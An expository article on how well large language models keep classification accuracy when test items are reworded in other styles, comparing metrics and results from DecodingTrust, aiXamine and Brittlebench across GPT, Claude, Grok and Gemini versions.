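# How well large language models cope with changes in writing style, and how this differs between model versions

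## What a style shift is and how robustness to it is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and produces text in reply to what a person types. People write in formal English or dialect, misspell words and imitate old books, but they mostly expect the same answer to the same question. A model is robust to style to the extent that its answers stay correct when only the style changes.

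A model can be asked to classify a sentence from a film review as favourable or unfavourable. One reviewer complained that a film was trying to be "fun, and bouncy, with energetic musicals" and that its humor "didn't quite engage this adult". *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a broad test of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used a paraphrasing program to put the sentence into biblical style, so that the film was trying to be "merry and bouncy with lively musicals" and the humor "did not quite entice this adult". Both versions are unfavourable, so if a model classifies the first correctly and the second wrongly, only the wording can account for the difference.

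A style shift is a change in vocabulary, syntax, tone or spelling that should leave the correct answer unchanged. A test item reworded in this way is called a meaning-preserving rewrite. Researchers want to know how much accuracy models lose under such shifts and whether newer models lose less than older ones. The answer to the second question depends a good deal on how they measure the loss.

### Same task, different inputs

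A distribution, in the statistical sense, assigns a probability to every text that might turn up. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on, or first faced in testing, and the data it meets later. Write *x* for an input, such as a review sentence, and *y* for its correct answer. The probability of meeting the pair splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

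The factor p(x) describes how often each input occurs. The factor p(y | x) describes which answer is correct for a given input, which amounts to the task itself. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers on language processing, classifies shifts by which factor changes. In a covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable) only the first one does:

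p_test(x) ≠ p_train(x), while p_test(y | x) = p_train(y | x)

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the shift with photographs of dogs. The training photographs show dogs on grass, and the test photograph shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, but the correct label for all of them is "dog".

A style shift is a covariate shift as long as the rewrite preserves the meaning, but rewriting can change the meaning. The paraphraser that Wang and colleagues used had a stronger setting that sometimes chose less probable words, which matched the target style more closely but preserved less of the meaning. At that setting, the humor that failed to engage an adult became "the quench not yet engaged this adult", which a careful human reader might not understand either. Errors on rewritten items can therefore come from the model or from the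 rewriter, and telling them apart requires a check of the rewritten items, preferably by people.

### Why "out-of-distribution" is a presumption

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution than the training data. To show that a text is OOD for a model, one has to know what the model was trained on. Providers of closed models, which outsiders can use only through the provider's service, do not publish this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the training mixture of such general-purpose models as usually opaque and warns that a model can look robust simply because a benchmark resembles its training text.

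Wang and colleagues had no access to the GPT models' web-scale training data, so they could not tell which common styles it already covered, and they concluded that existing datasets were unsuitable for their test. Instead, they rewrote 872 film-review sentences in styles that they expected to be rare in modern text: Shakespearean, biblical and that of Romantic poetry. They added a tweet style for comparison because tweets are common on the internet.

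This is a sensible way around the problem, but at best it shows that such text is rare in the training data. Shakespeare's plays and the King James Bible are out of copyright and are on many websites, so a model trained on web text has very probably processed both. Film reviews written in either style are less common, and that combination is presumably what is new to the model.

Wang and colleagues wrote that a transformed style "may fall outside" the training distribution. The evaluation platform *aiXamine* (2025) reuses their 9,592 sentences (872 originals in eleven versions each) but omits the "may", describing the paraphrases as sentences in styles that "fall outside the distribution" of the training data. The training data are still undisclosed.

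*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* calls such cases "assumed shift", meaning that researchers assume a difference between training and test data without verifying it. One of its examples is BIG-bench, a large benchmark with several tasks meant to test generalisation, for which the training data of the tested models were not public. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, make the same criticism of earlier robustness evaluations of LLMs. They add that nobody knows the true distribution of natural text, so any measurement of a shift has to rely on proxies.

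In some experiments, researchers choose the text a model is trained or fine-tuned on, so they have to presume less about which styles are new to it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used models trained from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories written by GPT-4 and expected to contain no typos. It then added one typo to each of a chosen percentage of words. The typos are new to models trained this way, and the researchers control how many there are, but these are toy models. Seegmiller and Preum instead fine-tuned mid-sized models on real user prompts they had selected and measured how far other prompts were from these. One of their measures, MAUVE, compares numerical representations of two collections of text, and a score near 0 means a large shift. Scores averaged 0.54 for prompts from different periods and 0.05 for prompts from different regions. These scores measure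 distance only from the fine-tuning prompts, not from the far larger body of text on which the base models had been trained earlier.

The presumption that a test's style is unfamiliar to the model matters most when an old model is compared with a new one. The new model has usually been trained on later web text, which may contain more of that style, or even the test items themselves (contamination). The test is then a smaller shift for the new model, and a smaller loss of accuracy would look like an improvement in robustness.

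### Attacks, new topics and other languages

Like a style shift, an adversarial attack changes the wording of an input, and a misspelt word can appear in either kind of test. They differ in how the tester chooses the change. An attacker searches for wording that makes a model fail. One method in *DecodingTrust*, SemAttack, uses the internal gradients of an open model to find the most damaging combination of word substitutions, and Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting texts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their Shakespearean word substitution, by contrast, turns "do" into "doth" regardless of how the model responds. Accuracy under attack therefore approximates a worst case, while accuracy under a style shift estimates how accurate the model is for someone who simply writes that way, and one cannot infer either figure from the other. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*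 (2023) attributes the difficulty of building one benchmark for all kinds of OOD data to "idiomatic lock-in" in each line of research and to different evaluation protocols.

A change of topic can change the correct answer. The standard example in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. The paper calls this change in p(y | x) a label shift. A new topic can also require new knowledge. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues asked the GPT models about events of early 2023, which the models had probably not learned about, and counted a refusal to answer as desirable. A reworded film review, by contrast, requires no knowledge that the original did not.

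Topic and style often change together. Telephone calls, for example, differ from government documents in both, so if a model is less accurate on the calls, it is hard to tell whether style is the cause.

Other languages come closer to counting as style shifts. Wang and colleagues grant that a language with few written sources can be viewed as a rare and unusual style, but they exclude translation tests because those tests reward accurate meaning in ordinary modern prose. A good translation into Chinese, for example, is expected to be in fluent modern Chinese, not Classical Chinese. A style shift in their sense stays within one language. Dialects make this boundary less clear, since linguists have no sharp line between a dialect and a language, but a dialect version of a test question fits the definition if its correct answer is still the same.

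### Accuracy drop, relative drop, error ratio and flip rate

Base accuracy is a model's accuracy on the original items, and shifted accuracy is its accuracy on the rewritten ones. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the difference between the two among the usual robustness metrics. Other ways of comparing them can rank models differently.

Suppose that model A's accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent when the style changes, and model B's from 96 to 88. In the formulas below, *a* is base accuracy and *s* is shifted accuracy, both in percent. *Lost* is the number of items that the model got right in the original and wrong in the rewrite, *gained* is the number it got wrong in the original and right in the rewrite, and *n* is the total number of items.

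| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | a − s | 10 points | 8 points |
| Relative drop | (a − s) / a | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| Error ratio | (100 − s) / (100 − a) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Flip rate | (lost + gained) / n | between 10% and 30% | between 8% and 16% |

B is more robust than A by accuracy drop but less robust by error ratio, and both calculations are correct. B's error rate rises by 8 points, from 4 to 12 percent, which triples it. A's rises by 10 points, from 10 to 20 percent, which doubles it.

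The accuracy drop is the number of additional wrong answers an operator can expect per hundred requests if all users switch to the new style. The relative drop is the net share of a model's correct answers that is lost. It can be misleading on tasks with few options. With two options, guessing alone gets about 50 percent right, so model A can lose only 40 points before it does no better than chance, and its drop is a quarter of that. A weak model can show a small drop only because its accuracy was already close to chance.

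The error ratio is how many times as often a person who writes in the unusual style gets a wrong answer as a person who writes standard prose. This is arguably the figure that matters for dialect speakers, who fare worse relative to everyone else with B than with A, even though B gives them fewer wrong answers. However, the ratio is unstable for strong models because it divides by their very small base error rate. On a test of 100 items, B makes 4 errors in the original style. If it had made 3, the ratio would be 4.0, and if it had made 5, it would be 2.4. One mislabelled item can therefore change the ratio substantially, while changing the accuracy drop by only one percentage point. If a model scores 100 percent in the original style, the ratio is undefined.

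Flip rate is the share of items whose answers change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when the style changes. If a model's accuracy on 100 items falls from 90 to 80 percent, it may have lost 10 correct answers and gained none, which is a flip rate of 10 percent, or lost 20 and gained 10, which is a flip rate of 30 percent. Accuracy can even stay the same while many answers flip, if equal numbers change in each direction. Computing the flip rate requires the result for every item, which many papers do not publish. Some flips are also unrelated to style, because most LLM services choose words partly at random and may answer an identical question differently the second time. A fair test therefore includes two runs of the original questions and uses the flips between them as a baseline.

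Someone choosing a model for users of the unusual style only needs to compare shifted accuracy, and B is the better choice, with 88 percent against 80. It is harder to determine whether B is robust to the shift or just more accurate in general. For that, researchers use effective robustness, which is how far a model's shifted accuracy is above or below what its base accuracy predicts, based on the trend among other models.

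All of these measures require an answer key. For open-ended requests, Seegmiller and Preum had another LLM judge pairs of responses from two models, one fine-tuned on the old prompts and the other on prompts like the new ones. They reported how often the first model lost. This loss rate shows how much training on prompts like the new ones would have helped, so it can't meaningfully be ranked alongside drops in accuracy.

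### What "the same model" can mean

Comparing an older model with a newer one also requires identifying both models. Everyday names such as GPT-4 and GPT-5 refer to generations, which are numbered releases in a model family. Within a generation, a provider may issue several snapshots, which are dated versions that it says it keeps fixed. An alias is a model name that the provider may point to a new snapshot at any time. Software accesses a model through an endpoint, the network address and model name under which the provider serves it.

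Wang and colleagues specified that they tested the March 1 version of GPT-3.5 and the March 14 version of GPT-4, both from 2023, so strictly speaking their results hold only for those two snapshots. OpenAI likewise advised customers in 2023 to pin gpt-4-0314 instead of the generic gpt-4, because a new version might do worse on some tasks, according to company text quoted in a user's post on its developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

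A model name does not always show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same form but refers to a single fixed snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists gpt-5.6 as an alias for gpt-5.6-sol. Another name, chat-latest, refers to whichever model is currently used in ChatGPT. The log has four entries for new versions of it between May 5 and August 6, 2026, so a paper that reports a result for chat-latest without a date does not identify which model it tested.

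A date of access helps only if someone can later work out which model version the alias pointed to on that day. In the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, one user asked when gpt-4o had started pointing to the snapshot of August 6, 2024. Another user replied with a list of aliases and their targets, which did not show when each alias had started pointing to its target. Sometimes there is no fixed version. In *Feature Request*, a user asked OpenAI for a dated snapshot of the GPT-5 chat model so that its behaviour would not change after results were published.

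Even a snapshot does not fix everything that affects a model's output. Anthropic states that the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stay the same for a given name, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally alter the model's visible behaviour slightly. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster by changing its serving software, and said that the weights were unchanged. In March it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images and told customers that some results might improve. Both models kept their names. Default settings also vary. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, it noted that the model's reasoning effort, roughly the amount of computation spent before an answer, now defaulted to "medium", so a tester who compares models at their defaults may also be comparing different settings.

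"The same model" may refer to a generation, whatever version an alias points to, one set of weights, or those weights together with particular software and settings. Only the last is enough to rerun an experiment exactly, and with a closed model, outsiders must rely on the provider for most of these details. Anthropic told customers in *The next generation of Claude Models* that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform that offered them, but customers cannot check this directly. Researchers use the term drift for changes over time in the answers given under the same model name. An outsider can see that the answers have changed but not why. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a researcher can keep the file and run the same version years later.

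## One test set rewritten in other styles, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

*DecodingTrust* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on rewritten film reviews in 2023, and other researchers have since given the same reviews to small versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3. Comparing the results gives a rough idea of how far newer models have reduced the drop in performance caused by unusual styles.

The models had the easy task of judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Wang and colleagues used all 872 sentences in the development set of SST-2, a public collection of sentences labelled positive or negative, so each sentence counts for 0.115 percentage points of accuracy. They kept the labels and reworded the sentences in ten ways. Because all ten versions test the same judgement on film reviews, the results are weak evidence of how style affects other tasks, such as answering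 medical or legal questions.

### Ten versions of 872 sentences

Two of the versions change individual words. Augment adds everyday noise such as extra spaces and misspellings, and Shake-W replaces modern words with Shakespearean ones. In one published sample, "the emotions are raw" becomes "the emotions art raw". This is ungrammatical in Elizabethan English, where "art" goes with "thou", but a modern reader can still follow it.

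The other eight versions restyle whole sentences as tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible or Romantic poetry, each at two settings. For these, Wang and colleagues used a method from Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*. A program could learn to turn modern English into biblical English from pairs of matching sentences, but for most styles nobody has a large collection of such pairs. Krishna and colleagues make their own. They take real sentences in the target style and run them through a paraphrasing model, which rewords them and removes most traces of the style. Then they train a second model to work backwards, from the plain paraphrase to the original sentence. Once trained, the second model can restyle plain sentences that it has never processed before. If *f*_para is the paraphraser and *f*_inv the backwards model for a given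 style, a review sentence *s* becomes

s′ = f_inv( f_para( s ) )

Both models are fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and is far weaker than the models under test. To make the paraphraser change as much wording as possible, Krishna and colleagues cut a corpus of about 50 million sentence pairs down to 75,000, discarding pairs that shared more than half of their words, had similar word order, or scored low on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. A film review is therefore thoroughly reworded twice, and it can lose some of its meaning each time. The second model is trained to reproduce text in the target style word for word, and nothing in that training checks whether a favourable review stays favourable.

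The setting *p* controls how the program chooses each word. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program takes the most probable words, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least *p*, and draws one of them at random in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the model assigns 0.45 to "merry", 0.25 to "glad" and 0.15 to "blithe". At *p* = 0.6 the list contains "merry" and "glad", which total 0.70, and the program picks "merry" about 64 percent of the time. At *p* = 0 the list contains only the most probable word, so the same input always gives the same output. Both settings choose the same word when the top word has a probability of 0.6 or more. When the model is less sure, *p* = 0.6 sometimes produces a less probable word.

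The garbled phrase about "the quench" quoted earlier came from a rewrite at p = 0.6. Another sample sentence says that a film will strike a nerve with anyone who has known family trauma. In Shakespearean style, the last part becomes "any man that ever hath been afeard of his own family" at p = 0 and "any whose family's ever been maimed" at p = 0.6. Both versions may well keep the sentiment, but they change the meaning.

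Krishna and colleagues measured this kind of movement on a separate set of Shakespearean lines with modern versions, using an automatic similarity score on which the human-written reference gets 100. The unchanged input scored 67.1, because the reference also uses different words. Their method scored 56.4 at p = 0, 53.7 at p = 0.6 and 47.6 at p = 0.9, so most of the movement away from the reference happens before any words are chosen at random, and p = 0.6 adds a little more. Human raters had accepted fewer than a quarter of the outputs of two earlier systems as paraphrases, and Krishna and colleagues report that their method did four to five times better in human evaluation. That is a large improvement over a poor starting point, but it does not establish that sentiment survives in film reviews, which they deliberately left out of their evaluation because earlier work had used them for changing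 sentiment.

### Half the drop, the same error ratio

Wang and colleagues asked both models to classify the sentences without any worked examples. The table below shows the accuracies they reported, along with drops and error ratios calculated from them.

| Version | GPT-3.5 accuracy (%) | GPT-4 accuracy (%) | GPT-3.5 drop (points) | GPT-4 drop (points) | GPT-3.5 error ratio | GPT-4 error ratio |
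|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.65 | 94.38 | – | – | – | – |
| Augment | 87.39 | 93.81 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Shake-W | 83.26 | 92.66 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Tweet, p = 0 | 82.00 | 90.37 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Tweet, p = 0.6 | 80.96 | 90.60 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Shakespeare, p = 0 | 80.05 | 89.11 | 8.6 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Shakespeare, p = 0.6 | 64.56 | 83.14 | 24.1 | 11.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
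| Bible, p = 0 | 70.99 | 84.52 | 17.7 | 9.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Bible, p = 0.6 | 63.07 | 83.14 | 25.6 | 11.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Poetry, p = 0 | 68.58 | 86.01 | 20.1 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Poetry, p = 0.6 | 69.27 | 85.78 | 19.4 | 8.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

GPT-4's accuracy drops less than GPT-3.5's in all ten versions, usually by about half as much. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that GPT-4 is more robust.

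The error ratios do not support that conclusion. On the biblical sentences at p = 0.6, GPT-3.5 goes from 99 wrong answers to 322 and GPT-4 from 49 to 147, so errors roughly triple for both. The two models' ratios never differ by more than 0.3 in any style, with GPT-4's slightly lower in seven versions and slightly higher in three. Differences that small mean little with 872 sentences. Treating the original and rewritten sets as independent samples gives a 95 percent range for the biblical ratio of about 2.7 to 4.0 for GPT-3.5 and 2.2 to 4.1 for GPT-4.

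GPT-4 made half as many errors on the original reviews, and each style multiplied both models' errors by about the same factor. This would happen if GPT-4 were better at judging film reviews in general, with no particular gain in handling styles. Effective robustness could distinguish a general improvement from a gain in handling styles, but two models are too few to calculate it.

Wang and colleagues included tweets as a familiar style for comparison, yet GPT-4 scored about 4 points lower on the tweet versions than on the original reviews, and GPT-3.5 about 7 points lower. Tweets are unlikely to be unfamiliar to either model, so some of the loss probably comes from the paraphrasing itself, which may also explain part of the loss in the other styles. With the tweets at p = 0.6 as the baseline instead of the original reviews, biblical style at the same setting multiplies GPT-3.5's errors by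 1.9 and GPT-4's by 1.8. This effect is still substantial, but smaller than the threefold increase over the original reviews. It is also an upper estimate, because the paraphraser may damage a review more when imitating scripture than when imitating a tweet.

Shake-W avoids most of this problem because it leaves sentence structure alone. GPT-4 got 15 fewer of the 872 sentences right on Shake-W than in the original wording. Its loss on Shakespearean sentences was three times as large at p = 0 and more than six times as large at p = 0.6. Old vocabulary alone was evidently a minor obstacle for GPT-4 but a bigger one for GPT-3.5, which got 47 fewer right.

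Raising *p* also affects styles differently. It lowers GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 15 points on Shakespeare and by 8 on the Bible, but slightly raises it on poetry. The sentences at p = 0.6 come from a single random run of the paraphraser. Another run would have produced different sentences, and one run can't show how much of the difference between, say, Bible and poetry would remain.

### Eight examples in the prompt

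A model that fails on biblical reviews because its training data contained little such text might do better after a few examples. Wang and colleagues tested this by placing eight labelled reviews in the prompt before the test sentence, either in their original wording or in the same style as the test sentence. The researchers ran each condition three times with different examples and averaged the results. All rewrites in this experiment used p = 0.6.

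| Test style | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, original-style examples | GPT-3.5, target-style examples | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, original-style examples | GPT-4, target-style examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.65 | 90.67 | – | 94.38 | 95.87 | – |
| Tweet | 80.96 | 83.45 | 83.45 | 90.60 | 93.00 | 93.16 |
| Shakespeare | 64.56 | 67.70 | 74.20 | 83.14 | 86.77 | 87.73 |
| Bible | 63.07 | 64.95 | 71.29 | 83.14 | 83.22 | 84.63 |
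| Poetry | 69.27 | 72.28 | 78.94 | 85.78 | 87.96 | 89.18 |

Ordinary examples helped a little almost everywhere, including on the original reviews. For GPT-3.5, examples in the matching style added another 6 to 7 points on Shakespeare, the Bible and poetry. This is good evidence that part of its loss came from unfamiliar wording, because only the style of the examples changed between the two conditions. The test sentences were the same, including those damaged by the rewriting. GPT-3.5's results varied by 2 or 3 points between runs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

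Matching examples raised GPT-4's score by only 1.0 to 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues reasonably interpret this as lower sensitivity to the style of the examples, but it also means that examples recovered less of what GPT-4 still lost when the style changed. GPT-4 scored 11.2 points lower on biblical reviews than on the originals, both without examples and with eight examples in the matching style. The ratio of its error rate on biblical reviews to that on the originals rose from 3.0 to 3.7, because the examples removed a larger share of its errors on the originals. GPT-3.5's ratio fell slightly, from 3.3 to 3.1.

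Eight more biblical reviews did little to improve GPT-4's answers to reviews in that style. Either eight were too few or unfamiliarity with the style was no longer the main problem.

### The same reviews with later models

The August 2026 edition of *aiXamine* reports scores on these sentences for 20 models, but some of its labels leave out which variant was tested. "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini; Claude 3.5 and 4.5 are both Haiku (Anthropic's small model); Grok 3 is a mini version; Grok 4 and 4.1 are fast versions; and Gemini 3 is a preview of the Flash version. GPT-4o is the full model, so comparing it with "GPT-5" means comparing a full model with a small one, and the full GPT-5 might have done better.

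The overall score in *aiXamine* is the simple average of the scores on the ten rewritten versions. Averaging Wang and colleagues' ten scores the same way gives 75.0 for GPT-3.5 and 87.9 for GPT-4, which puts all the models on one scale. The last column shows each model's error rate on the biblical sentences at p = 0.6 divided by its error rate on Augment.

| Model | Augment (%) | Bible, p = 0.6 (%) | Average of ten (%) | Bible errors / Augment errors |
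|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 87.39 | 63.07 | 75.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 93.81 | 83.14 | 87.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 92.89 | 81.31 | 86.95 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.50 | 82.91 | 89.46 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 91.63 | 81.54 | 87.00 | 2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.92 | 82.68 | 88.06 | 2.8 |
| Grok 3 mini | 94.61 | 84.29 | 89.59 | 2.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 95.30 | 84.40 | 89.97 | 3.3 |
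| Grok 4.1 Fast | 94.95 | 84.29 | 89.77 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 97.02 | 86.58 | 91.59 | 4.5 |

Most of the improvement came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 12.9 points higher on average. GPT-5 mini scored only 1.5 points higher than GPT-4, and GPT-4o scored slightly lower than the original GPT-4. Within *aiXamine*, where the set-up is the same for every model, the gains between generations are also small: 2.5 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, 1.1 from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Haiku 4.5, and 0.4 from Grok 3 mini to Grok 4 Fast. Grok 4.1 Fast then lost half of that last gain. The exception is Google's Flash line, which scored 88.6 with Gemini 2.0 and 88.3 with Gemini 2.5 before rising to 91.6.

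Percentage points make the later progress look smaller than it was, since a model with 88 percent accuracy has only 12 points left to gain. The average error rate fell by about half from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, from 25 to 12 percent. Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 8.4 percent, almost a third lower than GPT-4's, but this reduction took more than two years and several model generations.

Accuracy on the biblical sentences at p = 0.6 has hardly improved since GPT-4. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 classified 725 of the 872 sentences correctly, and GPT-5 mini 723. The three Grok models classified 735, 736 and 735. Gemini 3 Flash reached 755 and is the only model in the table above that is clearly ahead of the others. This is the hardest of the ten versions for nine of the ten models, and for GPT-4 it ties for hardest with Shakespeare at p = 0.6.

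Comparing scores across the two studies is less reliable than comparing them within *aiXamine*. The later researchers reached the closed models through OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers' models. They sent each sentence once, set the models to choose the most probable word every time, and left the providers' content filters on. They also had to decide how to handle answers that were neither "positive" nor "negative". According to the *aiXamine* edition of April 2025, the platform first flags refusals, off-topic replies and statements such as "I do not know", and then applies rules specific to each test. A garbled biblical sentence might well lead a model to reply that the sentiment is unclear, so a difference in such rules could easily change a score by a point or two. The gap of 1.5 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 mini is therefore too small to interpret. The gap of 12.9 points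 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is safe to interpret, because both figures come from the same study.

A more serious gap is that the published table in *aiXamine* lists scores only for the ten rewrites, although the eleven versions evidently include the original reviews. Without the score on the originals, one cannot calculate an accuracy drop or an error ratio for GPT-5 mini or any other recent model. The table only loosely supports *aiXamine*'s description of most models as consistently accurate across styles, since GPT-5 mini's scores range from 82.9 to 94.5.

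Augment can roughly stand in for the originals, since misspellings and extra spaces lower accuracy by only 1.3 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.6 for GPT-4. A model's score on Augment is therefore probably close to its base accuracy. By this approximate ratio, later models are no more robust than earlier ones, with GPT-5 mini at 3.1 and GPT-4 at 2.7. Gemini 3 Flash has the highest ratio, 4.5, because it makes so few errors on the misspelt reviews, but it also has the highest accuracy in the table and still gives the fewest wrong answers on biblical text.

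The researchers last tested these closed models in November and December, evidently of 2025, so the comparison leaves out closed models released in 2026. The newest closed model it includes was still a preview at the time. The table also includes open-weight models, some of which match or outperform closed ones here.

### Damaged sentences, wrong labels or a real weakness

Scores on the biblical and Shakespearean sentences may have levelled off because models still have trouble with these styles, or because a higher score isn't possible on this test.

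The paraphraser may have reversed or erased the sentiment of some reviews. If a rewrite turns praise into criticism, a model that classifies the new sentence correctly is marked wrong because the test keeps the old label. Random word choice makes such errors more likely, and accuracy on Shakespeare falls sharply between p = 0 and p = 0.6 for every closed model above with clear scores at both settings. *aiXamine* attributes the lower scores on style transfers to deeper changes in syntax and vocabulary, but damage to the meaning would produce the same pattern.

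The samples printed by Wang and colleagues give some reason to suspect that rewriting changed the meaning of reviews, but they don't prove it. In one, a double negative ("You wo n't not like roger") becomes a single negative ("Ye won't like roger"), which reverses the judgement. But the supposed original is already odd English, and another in the same list contains the word "liketh". Some altered sentences may be in the wrong column, in which case the rewrite about Roger may be faithful to the real review.

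If the paraphraser changed the sentiment of even a moderate share of the sentences, the conclusion about GPT-4 would change. Suppose, for illustration, that it reversed the sentiment of 10 percent of the biblical reviews at p = 0.6, or 87 sentences, and that both models classified those sentences by their new sentiment. All 87 would count as errors for both models. After removing them, GPT-4 would have 60 errors on the remaining 785 sentences, and its error ratio would fall from 3.0 to about 1.4. GPT-3.5 would have 235 errors, and its ratio would fall only from 3.3 to about 2.6. GPT-4 would then be far more robust than GPT-3.5 by either measure, and the nearly equal original ratios would be the result of bad test items.

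Wrong labels in SST-2 itself would lower all scores by about the same amount, because a review with the wrong label counts against a good model in every style. They therefore cannot explain why biblical sentences are harder than misspelt ones, but they would distort the ratio. If 20 of the 872 labels were wrong and both models always gave the true answer for those reviews, removing those reviews would raise GPT-4's biblical ratio from 3.0 to 4.4 and GPT-3.5's from 3.3 to 3.8.

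Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the label on only 26 of the misspelt reviews, against 117 of the biblical ones at p = 0.6. Unless it had memorised the labels, wrong labels should therefore account for at most a few dozen of its errors. Memorisation is a real possibility, since both SST-2 and the rewritten sentences were public long before these models came out. A model that matches a damaged rewrite to its original review could even be marked correct for giving the original label to a sentence that now means the opposite.

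Some of the errors also come from weaknesses in the models. GPT-3.5 scored 6 points higher on the biblical sentences when given examples in the same style, a gain that wrong labels and damaged sentences cannot easily explain. Among later models, Gemini 3 Flash got 32 more of the biblical sentences right than GPT-5 mini. Unless memorization or lucky guesses explain that difference, at least 32 of GPT-5 mini's 149 errors were avoidable. Most of the 149 remain unexplained.

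A simple first check is whether different models fail on the same sentences. This requires no new tests, because *aiXamine* publishes the individual answers on its website. GPT-5 mini made 149 errors on the biblical sentences at p = 0.6, and Grok 4 Fast made 136. If the errors fell at random, the two models would share about 23. A much larger overlap would suggest that something in the sentences causes the errors, but it would not show whether those sentences were damaged or just difficult.

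To settle that, several people who are comfortable with older English would need to label the rewritten sentences without seeing the original reviews or their labels, with "unclear" as an option. If they agree on the original label, the rewrite kept the sentiment, and a model that gets the sentence wrong has made a real error. If they agree on the opposite label, the rewrite reversed the sentiment. If they disagree with each other or choose "unclear", the rewrite probably removed the sentiment. The same people should also label the original reviews, so that mistakes in the original labels are not blamed on the paraphraser.

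The biblical and Shakespearean sets at p = 0.6 together contain 1,744 sentences, few enough for human readers to label. Even a random sample of 200 from one set would measure a damage rate of around 10 percent to within about 4 points. If readers matched the original labels on about 97 percent of the biblical sentences, Gemini 3 Flash's 87 percent would show a real weakness of about 10 points. If they matched on only about 87 percent, the best models would already match a careful human reader, and this test could hardly show any further progress in newer models.

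## Typos, synonyms and paraphrases applied to standard benchmarks

The easiest way to test models on tasks other than judging film reviews is to alter an existing benchmark, which already has an answer key. Researchers have added typos and stray spaces, replaced words with synonyms, turned active sentences into passive ones and paraphrased whole questions. Reported losses range from zero to more than 20 points, and much of that variation comes from differences in how each team altered the text and scored the replies.

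### Fifteen changes to eight benchmarks

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen changes to benchmark questions, grouped into four kinds. Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, merge or split words, or delete stopwords (short function words such as "of" and "to"). Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. Paraphrasing rewords the question with synonyms, with a new sentence structure or freely. Padding and augmentation leave the question's wording unchanged, so they are hardly style shifts, but they are useful for comparison.

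Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU (a broad exam in the sciences and humanities), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. In the other two, the model must write computer code (HumanEval) or answers to arithmetic word problems (GSM8K).

At the default setting, each word has a 50 percent chance of getting a typo, so the results reflect text with more errors than ordinary careless typing produces. Romanou and colleagues therefore checked whether the questions could still be answered after the four riskiest changes: typos, deleted stopwords, merged words and split words. They had GPT-5 compare 2,400 altered questions with their originals, and it flagged five as having lost information needed for the answer. The paper therefore reports that 99.8 percent of the questions kept that information.

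Three people also labelled 35 questions for each combination of benchmark and change, and their labels agreed with GPT-5's in 94 percent of cases. GPT-5 marked only 0.2 percent of questions as damaged, so if both figures refer to the same yes-or-no judgement, nearly all of the 6 percent of disagreements must be questions that people considered damaged and GPT-5 did not. This casts doubt on the 0.2 percent figure. Damage of around 6 percent would be about as large as many of the accuracy drops in the study, although a model can often pick the right option for a slightly damaged question.

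The table shows results on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt. For each kind of change, it gives the largest drop in points caused by any variant. The last column averages these four drops.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
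| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
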